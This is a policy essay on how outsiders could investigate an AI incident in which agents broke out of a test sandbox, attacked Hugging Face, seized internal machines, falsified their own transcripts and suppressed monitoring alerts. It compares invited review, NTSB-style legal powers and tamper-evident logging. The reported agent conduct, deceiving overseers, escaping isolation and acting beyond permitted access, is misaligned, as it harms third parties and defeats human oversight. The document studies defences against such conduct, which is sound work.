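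OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

The assessors do not claim to have what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the OpenAI agreements, argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo's own pilot falls short of that standard, and Apollo describes it as a first step towards broader rights.

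Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the agreements because nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them, but thinks they break Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, and did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. Defenders of invited review can point out that access has grown, from the two days first agreed in July to six days in all by mid-August, and then to several weeks or months under the November agreements. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. But a developer can also offer less than it promised, as OpenAI did in November, and an invited reviewer has no way to hold it to the original offer.

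The restrictions weaken invited review most when the developer's managers and staff may be at fault. An investigator mostly needs transcripts and logs to find out what agents did, and the August team learned a great deal without reading anybody's Slack messages. But explaining why staff let an agent keep running after an alert requires those messages, along with interviews that the company did not arrange. OpenAI left that kind of question out of the August investigation.

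In a footnote to its August report, METR says that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". It was aware that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and says this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI's comments also went beyond redactions, and METR responded by making corrections and changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

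This pressure comes from METR's need for access, not from money. METR took no fee from OpenAI, and in the six months to August it raised commitments of about $71 million. But the better the access OpenAI gives it, the more METR stands to lose by giving offence. The same would be true of any organisation that hopes to be invited back.

METR replies that it stands by its "substantive claims and conclusions about the questions in scope". There are good reasons to believe it. The report contains findings that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI, such as agents' large-scale research into falsifying their own records. METR could also have stayed quiet about its incomplete data, but it warned of this in an earlier draft. It deserves credit, too, for disclosing the pressure, which readers could not otherwise have known about. Still, the reply covers only the accuracy of what METR wrote. Readers cannot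 learn from it what METR would have emphasised, or which sentences it would have kept, if it had not needed to think about the next invitation.

Publishing the terms answers part of the objection. METR printed its seven questions, its dates and the limits of its data, so readers can see that the report is not a judgement on OpenAI's management. Transluce went further by promising to list refused requests, since terms written in advance cannot show where an investigation later met resistance. But neither the terms nor a list of refusals would show whether a reviewer softened a paragraph at the developer's request. Readers would also need a list of the changes the developer asked for and the reviewer's response to each, perhaps with confidential details removed. Keeping such a list would take little work, and a developer that wanted credit for an independent review would have a reason to agree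 to it.

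## The case for investigators with legal power to take evidence

In August OpenAI decided which transcripts METR's team read, which days the investigation covered and which questions it answered. People who want investigators to have compulsory powers object that a company under investigation should not choose the evidence against it. Their objection holds even if OpenAI hid nothing, because honest staff will still hand over what they consider relevant, and outsiders can't tell an honest choice from a self-serving one.

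Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, made a version of this complaint although his own organisation had taken part in the outside investigation. In an article carried by The Indian Express, he said the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the agreement did not cover, probably mattered more for judging the incident's severity.

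Elected politicians fared no better than researchers. On 10 August, members of Congress complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had "yet to release the relevant logs" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI replied on 2 September without sending them. Casar called this unwillingness "deeply concerning" and gave the company until 15 September to answer in full. But a letter from a member of Congress has no legal force, because the power to issue subpoenas belongs to committees.

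In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI compared the attack with a plane crash. They wrote that government experts arrive at a crash with authority to compel evidence, whereas the people who examined this incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". That is true of the records inside OpenAI, but Hugging Face examined its own servers without asking anyone. Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body for serious AI incidents, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

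### How the NTSB takes control of evidence

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates all civil aviation accidents and serious incidents in other kinds of transport (Fortune, 2025). It does not regulate or punish airlines.

The board's control over the evidence starts before its investigators arrive. Federal regulations require an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and all records about the flight until the board takes custody of them or releases them. Until then, nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, protect it from further damage or protect the public. Anyone who has to move it must, if possible, first record its original position with sketches, notes and photographs. After a jet crash in North Carolina killed seven people, the board's investigators examined the wreckage and recovered the cockpit voice recorder, PBS reported.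 The board's own laboratory reads the recorders, and the board can also inspect company records, test parts and subpoena witnesses.

Even so, the board relies on the companies involved. Under its party system, it invites the manufacturer, the airline and others with relevant technical knowledge to join the investigation. Their engineers work in groups led by NTSB investigators, and the regulations exclude lawyers and insurers' representatives. Parties can submit proposed findings, but the board decides the probable cause. At a hearing in May 2026 on the crash of UPS Flight 2976, the chair of the NTSB (2026) said its staff would write the final report and present it at a public meeting, so that people could see who was doing the work.

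The NTSB can also discipline a party. In 2024, while the board was investigating how a door plug panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, Boeing gave reporters unreleased information about the investigation. The board then cut off the company's access to what investigators were finding. Boeing needed the investigators' goodwill to stay informed, whereas METR's team needed the company's goodwill when it was at OpenAI's offices in August.

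The same investigation showed that the legal power to demand records does not help when a company never made them or no longer has them. The board wanted to know who had opened the door plug at the factory, but Boeing said it could find no record of the work. Security camera footage that might have helped had been overwritten.

### Which parts would work for AI records

The duty to preserve evidence is the easiest part to transfer. A law could require a developer to suspend all routine deletion once it learns of a serious incident, and to copy a compromised machine before wiping it. OpenAI's responders had good reason to hurry when they wiped compromised machines in July. The aviation rule also allows for urgency but requires people to document what they disturb.

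The party system would also be useful, because no agency could understand a developer's research cluster without the engineers who built it. Those engineers would still have to explain the log formats and run most of the searches. METR's team could only propose searches, but a government investigator would decide what to search for, could watch the search run and could order another one.

Custody is harder to establish for AI logs than for aircraft wreckage. An agency can keep the original wreckage, which the owner seldom needs back, but it would normally take copies of a developer's logs because they sit on systems still in use. A flight recorder is also sealed and separate from the people it records, and regulations specify what it must capture. AI developers in the United States mostly decide for themselves what to log, and their agents may be able to tamper with the logs. If a federal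 team had arrived at OpenAI on 20 July, it would have found the same falsified tool calls in the transcripts that METR found, but it could also have taken the network logs at the same time and compared them with the transcripts.

An air-crash investigator can also test a suspect part. The nearest equivalent would be to rerun the internal research model under the conditions of the ExploitGym test. METR's team could not do this, but an agency could order it. Because the model had already broken out of one isolated environment, the agency would need a much safer place to run it, probably at OpenAI and with OpenAI's help.

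### What existing AI laws let officials demand

Most laws written for AI developers require them to report incidents, but far fewer give officials a right to the underlying records. In the table, the dates and deadlines for the three state laws and the EU's Code of Practice come from a summary by METR (2026), and those for high-risk systems come from the EU AI Act.

| Law | Deadline for a report | What the developer must keep | Can officials demand raw records? |
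|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No duty to preserve incident evidence | Not under SB 53, though the attorney general has general powers to investigate |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Largely as in California | Probably as in California |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | The unredacted audit report, while the model is deployed and for five years after | Officials may request access to the audit report; no comparable right to incident logs |
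| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days at most, and sooner for deaths or disrupted infrastructure | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Yes, the logs, on a reasoned request |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code of Practice | Incident documentation, for at least five years | The European Commission can demand information and access to the model; whether that reaches every transcript is unsettled |

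California law may not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

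KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further and says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to elicit deception and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet.

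In July, the public also did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR established in August that some had, three weeks after a 15-day deadline running from 20 July would have expired. The legal duty therefore depended partly on facts that came out only because OpenAI had volunteered for an investigation.

California would have learned little even from a mandatory report. Under SB 53, a developer need only state when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether the model was in use inside the company, and add a "short and plain" summary. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, SB 53 does not allow the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, to require a technical investigation or a follow-up. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, predicted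 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The Illinois law gives outsiders more access. From 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, though it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying. But the auditor's task is to check whether the developer followed its own published procedures. An auditor might examine whether OpenAI escalated the 27 June alert as its procedures required, but would have no general mandate to establish why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

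#### The European rules

The EU AI Act has the closest equivalent to the aviation rule on wreckage. Once the Act's duties on high-risk systems (such as software that screens job applicants) apply, Article 19 will require providers to keep automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Article 73 will require providers to report and investigate serious incidents. During an investigation, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before telling the authorities. Article 21 will give the authorities access to the logs.

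Article 73 is weaker than the wreckage rule in that the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system but does not need their permission. An authority notified on a Friday evening may find on Monday that the system has changed. These articles also would not have covered the July agents, because an internal hacking test is not a high-risk system under the Act.

Separate rules govern the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their providers to document serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack there. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Under Articles 91 and 92, the European Commission can demand information from a provider and evaluate a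 model itself, with access to source code if necessary. It can fine a company that refuses. Those powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. They exist mainly to check compliance, but they are much stronger than any in the American AI laws.

Their reach over purely internal models is doubtful. The Act generally applies to models placed on the EU market, and OpenAI says it never meant to release the research model that was mainly responsible for the attack. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the Act covers the attack because GPT-5.6 Sol, released to the public on 9 July, took part in it, and that OpenAI therefore had to report the research model's role as well. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the attack.

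The definition of a serious incident is just as uncertain. Legislators wrote it for AI systems, and it covers harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines extend it to serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind courts. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded the Ruby programming language's package registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office.

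#### Proposals to close the gaps in California

California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems with outside experts and publish what it finds. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. They would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

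OpenAI also wants to toughen California's AI law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company proposes to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face. It would apparently exclude the 19 July incident, in which agents took over a cluster of OpenAI's own machines, unless the agents also put someone else's confidential data at risk. Internal incidents like this are the ones outsiders are least likely to hear about by other means.

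### What courts add

A lawsuit gives a company's opponent powers that none of these reporting laws provides. In American federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. During discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other, a party can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and ask the judge to settle disputes over access. If a company loses records it should have kept and they can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The most severe penalties, such as telling the jury to assume the lost records were unfavourable to the company, require a finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. State courts have comparable rules.

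The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI shows how these powers apply to AI logs. The newspaper sued in December 2023, claiming that OpenAI had trained its models on Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce those articles. Other publishers brought similar claims, and the federal court in Manhattan handled the cases together. Records of users' conversations could show how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles, but OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it.

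In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June over OpenAI's objection that it violated users' privacy, and the duty to save new logs ended in late September. The court's order overrode OpenAI's retention policy for more than four months, but it could not recover the conversations that OpenAI had deleted in the sixteen months between the filing of the suit and the order.

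The two sides next disagreed over which logs the publishers should see. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. She reasoned that conversations that did not reproduce any articles could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

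METR's team had faced almost the same problem with its first transcripts. It got a better sample by warning that it would publicly report the first sample's weakness, whereas the publishers got theirs through a court order that OpenAI had to obey.

Even so, OpenAI kept a good deal of control in the copyright case, because it held the logs and removed the identifying details itself. Earlier, the publishers' experts had searched OpenAI's training data on machines it provided, and in November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased the experts' programs and search results from one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, and the experts had to redo some of their work. The Times' lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. A court or agency could prevent this kind of accident by requiring investigators to keep their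 work on their own machines.

Legal privilege also limits what a court can obtain. OpenAI says it retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, so it could try to withhold the firm's analysis. It could not withhold the logs merely because CrowdStrike had read them. Courts sometimes reject claims of privilege over such analysis. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the company would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit.

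### The investigations and bills now pending

California is the furthest along. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California law means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The court has not yet ruled on either claim.

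OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that the company has been open about its efforts to understand and fix it (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

In its complaint, the state says OpenAI told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. It still suggests that a state with a subpoena can learn about incidents well beyond the one that prompted its inquiry. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI may have volunteered the figure before the subpoena.

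If the case reaches discovery, the state can ask for much of what the August agreement excluded. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety. To prove that, his lawyers will need to show what employees knew and when. They will probably want internal messages about the 27 June alert and testimony from the staff who decided that nobody needed to stop the run.

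Other states have started to ask questions, and the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a coalition of 15 states. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters in September that the commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The commission can compel documents and testimony but normally keeps what it collects confidential, so the public may learn little unless it brings a case.

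Senator Josh Hawley has opened an investigation through a subcommittee he leads, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Senator Richard Blumenthal told OpenAI in a letter of 9 September that he was troubled by reports that it had restricted independent auditing of the incident (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the attack and on wider patterns in agent incidents.

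Several bills would increase federal oversight. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two that House members proposed in July. The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a bipartisan bill would require security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers a third bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, which would have the standards agency NIST write largely voluntary standards for identifying agents on a network. Axios also mentions a Senate bill from Mark Warner that would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. According to Semafor, the leaders of a separate bipartisan effort in the Senate had not published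 their text in September.

These proposals mostly concern what happens before an incident or how to stop one. Audits might improve a developer's logging, and a halt order might preserve a system as it stood. But as described so far, none would create a body like the NTSB, with a duty to investigate particular incidents and the power to take custody of the evidence.

### Delay, expertise, secrecy and candour

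Using legal power to get evidence is often slow. The NTSB usually takes one to two years to finish an investigation, and the dispute over ChatGPT logs was still before the district judge two years after the Times sued. METR, by contrast, published four weeks after its agreement with OpenAI. A developer may train several new models while a court decides what evidence is relevant, so findings about the old ones could arrive too late to change much.

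However, the evidence can be secured long before the investigation ends. A duty to preserve it could start within hours of an incident. The NTSB normally publishes a preliminary report within about a month, and an AI agency could do the same. The parties to a lawsuit, by contrast, have little reason to publish anything early.

Lack of expertise is the more serious practical problem. Arnold and Llerena concede that no government agency has both the mandate and the knowledge to investigate an incident like this one. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, at salaries a government would struggle to match. The proposed agency would therefore hire outside groups such as METR. These experts would still need to stay on good terms with developers for their other work, but the agency would control their access, so they would not depend on an invitation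 for the next investigation.

The agency would also need AI models to read the transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said in an article carried by The Indian Express that the models his team used were "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. Those models were similar to the ones in the attack. A public agency with its own budget could check one company's records with another company's model.

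Critics of compulsion also worry about trade secrets and dangerous information. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, replies that nuclear and aircraft companies also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders still get access to their systems. Her comparison supports giving outsiders access, but keeping the material secret afterwards is harder. US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings. But NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* reports that in 2026 people used AI to reconstruct cockpit audio from images of its sound spectrum that the board had published, and the board temporarily closed its entire public docket in response.

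Litigation has the opposite problem, because it can keep too much secret. Courts commonly let companies mark the evidence they hand over as confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone discusses that evidence in public. California might learn exactly why staff let the agents continue, then settle on terms that keep the answer from other developers and the public. A short public account of the causes could improve safety more than a large penalty would.

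The California case gives some support to the objection about candour. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited OpenAI's report, from early October, that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited OpenAI's published research on how supervision becomes harder as models improve. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that publishing less would have given the state less to use. Individual employees have even more reason to be careful once their words may become evidence against them or their employer.

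Aviation separates the search for causes from blame. By law, nobody can use the NTSB's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Arnold and Llerena would add other limits for AI. A single agency would be in charge, and it would investigate only on clear triggers and stay within the incident. Some confidential information would have legal protection. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a safe harbour protecting developers from sanctions for incidents they report.

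With these protections, an agency would probably get franker answers from engineers than Bonta's lawyers will. The protections would not, and should not, give a developer immunity. The aviation rule protects the board's report, but the underlying maintenance records can still be obtained through a court. The same would be true of a developer's logs, so the developer would still have a motive to keep fewer of them unless the law also specified what it must record.

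## The case for logs that outsiders can check without trusting the developer

OpenAI made its copy of the agents' message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and nobody outside the company can rule out that entries changed during that week. A subpoena would not have resolved this doubt, because investigators would have received the records as they stood by then. To address this problem before any incident happens, some computer scientists want developers to send a fingerprint of their logs to an outside party every few minutes while their agents are running. If an agent, an employee or an intruder later altered an entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprint, which an outsider could check with a short calculation.

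The arrangement would help an invited reviewer and a government investigator equally. The outside party needs no legal power and never reads the logs, so the developer reveals no secrets. An honest developer could also prove that it had not altered its records.

### Chaining the entries

The cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a computer that keeps a log and may later fall into an attacker's hands. In their scheme, each entry carries a hash that covers the entry itself and the hash before it. In simplified form:

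hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, content of entry *n*)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a block of zeros. The table applies this to the hypothetical coding agent that deleted a customer's database at 14:05. The four-character hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the entry before | Own hash | Own hash after a full rewrite |
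|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03 Agent opens the customer's folder | 0000 | 5e1a | 5e1a |
| 2 | 14:05 Agent deletes the database | 5e1a | 9c47 | 71e5 |
| 3 | 14:06 Agent lists the remaining files | 9c47 | 2bd0 | a90c |
| 4 | 14:08 Agent reports that it has finished | 2bd0 | f683 | 38f2 |

Suppose an engineer changes entry 2 to "Agent lists the files". The entry's hash becomes 71e5, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 9c47, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. If the engineer updates entry 3 with the new hash, entry 3's hash also changes and no longer matches the one in entry 4. The engineer can update every later entry the same way, which produces the hashes in the last column. A computer can do this quickly even for a long log, and the new chain passes every internal check.

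Only someone who already has the original log's final hash, f683, can catch the engineer. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes an open-source logging tool whose author, Brian Kuan, calls this person a witness. The witness is outside the operator's control and periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. To fool the witness, the engineer would need a different four-entry log that also ends in f683. Nobody knows a practical way to construct one if the log uses a modern hash function.

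Schneier and Kelsey added a protection for the time between contacts with the outside party. The logging computer starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine. After each entry, it replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at entry 100 can find only the current key and cannot work backwards to the earlier ones, so the trusted machine will detect any forgery of entries 1 to 99 when it checks the log. The protection is weaker against the log's owner than against intruders, because the owner could have kept a copy of the first key.

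### Proofs short enough for outsiders to use

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that a log's owner might be dishonest from the start. It also presents a method that reduces the work of checking. To confirm that one entry belongs to a hash chain, an outsider has to follow the chain from that entry to the latest hash. The paper estimates that this takes about 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million entries, compared with 3 kilobytes for its own method.

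They arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which a program combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. That last hash is the root, and it depends on every entry. Four entries give this tree:

```
              root
            /      \
         h12        h34
        /   \      /   \
      h1     h2  h3     h4
      |      |   |      |
   entry 1   2   3      4
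```

A witness who holds the root can check that entry 2 belongs to the log without seeing the other three entries:

1. The developer supplies entry 2 and two hashes, h1 and h34.
2. The witness computes h2 from entry 2.
3. The witness combines h1 with h2 to get h12.
4. The witness combines h12 with h34 and compares the result with the stored root.

If the developer had changed entry 2, the last step would give a different root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of eight entries needs three hashes and a log of sixteen needs four.

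The same design already protects web browsing. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out its current rules, including how to divide a log whose size is not a power of two. The left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the right branch takes the rest. A log of the 1.2 million message-board entries that METR's team worked with would have 1,048,576 entries (2^20) in its left branch. Proving that one of those entries is in the log would take 21 hashes, 20 from within the left branch and one for the right branch. Entries in the right branch would need at most 19. With the common 32-byte hashes, the longest proof would be 672 bytes.

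The witness must also be able to confirm that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries at the end. Suppose the witness holds the root of the four-entry tree, and the log then grows to eight entries. In the larger tree, the old root is the hash of the left branch. The developer supplies one hash covering entries 5 to 8, and the witness combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If they match, nobody can have changed the first four entries, because the witness used its own copy of the old root.

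When the old log's size is not a power of two, its root does not appear in the new tree, and the developer has to supply a few more hashes. RFC 9162 gives the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven, where the proof has four hashes. The witness rebuilds the old root from two of them and the new root from all four, which shows that both trees contain the same first three entries. For a log of 1.2 million entries, this kind of proof needs at most 22 hashes.

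If OpenAI had committed its transcripts and server logs in this way from May, METR's team could have checked each transcript against a root from the day of the run. The team could also have compared the witness's count of entries with any manifest of the exported files.

### Late commitments and conflicting copies

A commitment protects an entry only from the moment the witness receives it. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that once an attacker controls the computer, it "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants".

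If the Artifactory server that OpenAI took offline on 5 July had been sending out a root every minute, an investigator could now check the entries from before the agents took control and date every later entry to the minute, although the agents might have fabricated those later entries. A developer can also hold back its roots while it decides what to do about an embarrassing entry, so someone has to watch for late roots.

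A dishonest developer could also keep two logs, showing one to METR and the other to California's attorney general. Each log would have a valid root and valid proofs, so neither reader would see anything wrong until they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can show different views to different clients, but treat the remedy as out of scope. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors share roots with one another, or that the log's owner publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

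*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tests a prototype that groups an AI agent's log entries into batches and writes each batch's Merkle root to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The researchers forked a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten different points. With hash chains and Merkle trees alone, their verifier detected none of the forks, because each version of the log was internally consistent. With the published roots, it detected all ten. Different entries produce different roots, so the verifier was bound to detect the forks if the software worked, and the result is mainly a check on the code.

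Whoever witnesses the log must be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires people to trust the operator.

### Events that nobody recorded

The most serious gap is that events can fail to reach the log at all. OpenAI (2026) described this failure in the audit logs that business customers use to see who created an access key, added a user or changed a project. In November 2025, OpenAI split one large internal service into several smaller ones and omitted a setting on one of them. From then on, the system silently dropped 18 types of audit event from the functions that had moved to that service.

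A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring that should have caught the error, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events. OpenAI learned of the problem about three months later, when customers complained. On 19 February 2026, engineers opened an incident at 16:47, found the missing setting and deployed a fix by 19:04.

Recovering the old events was much harder. OpenAI asked Microsoft's Azure cloud service for detailed records of database changes, but Azure had none, and OpenAI's own systems had kept only some of the history. OpenAI could rebuild part of the log from the current state of its databases, but for six event types it could recover only the latest change to each item. Its remaining data did not show who had made the changes or from which internet address, and OpenAI says those details "are lost". They would often be the most important part of the entry for an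 investigator.

A hash chain over these audit logs would have passed every check from November to February, because the events that arrived were genuine and in order, and a hash chain cannot reveal events that the system never wrote. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a general version of this for any log that an agent and its operator write themselves. An agent could follow the rules, or it could do exactly the same things and also send one forbidden email that it did not record. The log would be identical in both cases, including its hashes, signatures and outside commitments, so no examination of the log alone could tell them apart.

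In Zhao's worked example, constructed for teaching, a firm's agent sends documents by email. The agent's signed log contains three messages and passes verification, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using that account, and the investigator would need another record from the gateway to find out.

A witness could still have helped OpenAI's customers if OpenAI had given it a count for each type of event. The counts for the dropped types would have fallen sharply in November, and someone could have asked why. A single total might have hidden the drop among millions of other events. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected falls in the count of each event type. It also advises customers to consult their own records of identities and changes for the missing months.

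### False entries and a second record

A developer can perfectly preserve a log entry that is false. If OpenAI had committed the July agents' transcripts as the agents produced them, the witness would have received hashes of falsified transcripts.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave aider, an open-source coding assistant, a hash chain over its own log and then made its scaffolding write false records. In 14 runs the scaffolding left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

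Omissions also occurred without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts only one command per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of its 28 records lacked commands that the model had sent, for this and one other reason.

Dai and colleagues add a second record that the scaffolding cannot write to. A separate program logs all traffic between the scaffolding and the model, every process that starts, and every file that changes. Comparing this record with the scaffolding's own log, in both directions, reveals missing and fabricated entries. This comparison exposed all 28 falsified aider records. In a harder test with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the team set its comparison rules before the runs began. It then found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

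They also built scaffolding that changed the output of a failed software test to a pass before the model saw it. The log of model traffic contained the same false pass. The log of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because the operating system had recorded that the test program ended in failure.

These are good results for tasks of up to seven minutes, but they depend partly on the agents having no way around the logging program. In Dai and colleagues' GPT-5.5 runs, no agent found a way around it. That condition did not hold in July, when the agents broke out of their isolation.

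The other condition is that an independent party keeps its own copy. To guard against an operator who rewrites the second record, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. But when OpenAI tests its own model, it is the developer, the operator and the model provider, so a separate record would have to come from a cloud supplier, an internet provider or the victim. In July, Hugging Face was the source of that separate record.

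### Cost, privacy and the duty to delete

Computing the hashes takes little time. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulations, the full system took a median of about 48 millionths of a second per event and used 512 bytes of storage per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. Publishing the roots costs more than computing the hashes, and the price depends on how often the developer publishes them. The table gives their estimates for 100,000 events at one per second. The cheaper network in the last column handles transactions in bulk and settles them on the main Ethereum blockchain.

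| Events per batch | Longest wait before a commitment | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar figures depend on assumed fees and an assumed price for Ethereum's currency. A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. For AI incidents, a developer could instead send the same 32-byte root to a regulator, a university and a rival company, and an investigator could check that all three had received the same one. *NovaFabric* (2026) takes a similar approach, with an independent timestamp for each agent session and a Merkle log for each customer.

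Storing the records is a larger burden. A second record like Dai and colleagues' needs about as much space as the log it checks. Theirs took 2.78 times as much space as the log because two of the tools rewrote their whole file at every step. Somebody also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log nobody audits is not tamper-evident, because its owner can change it without being caught.

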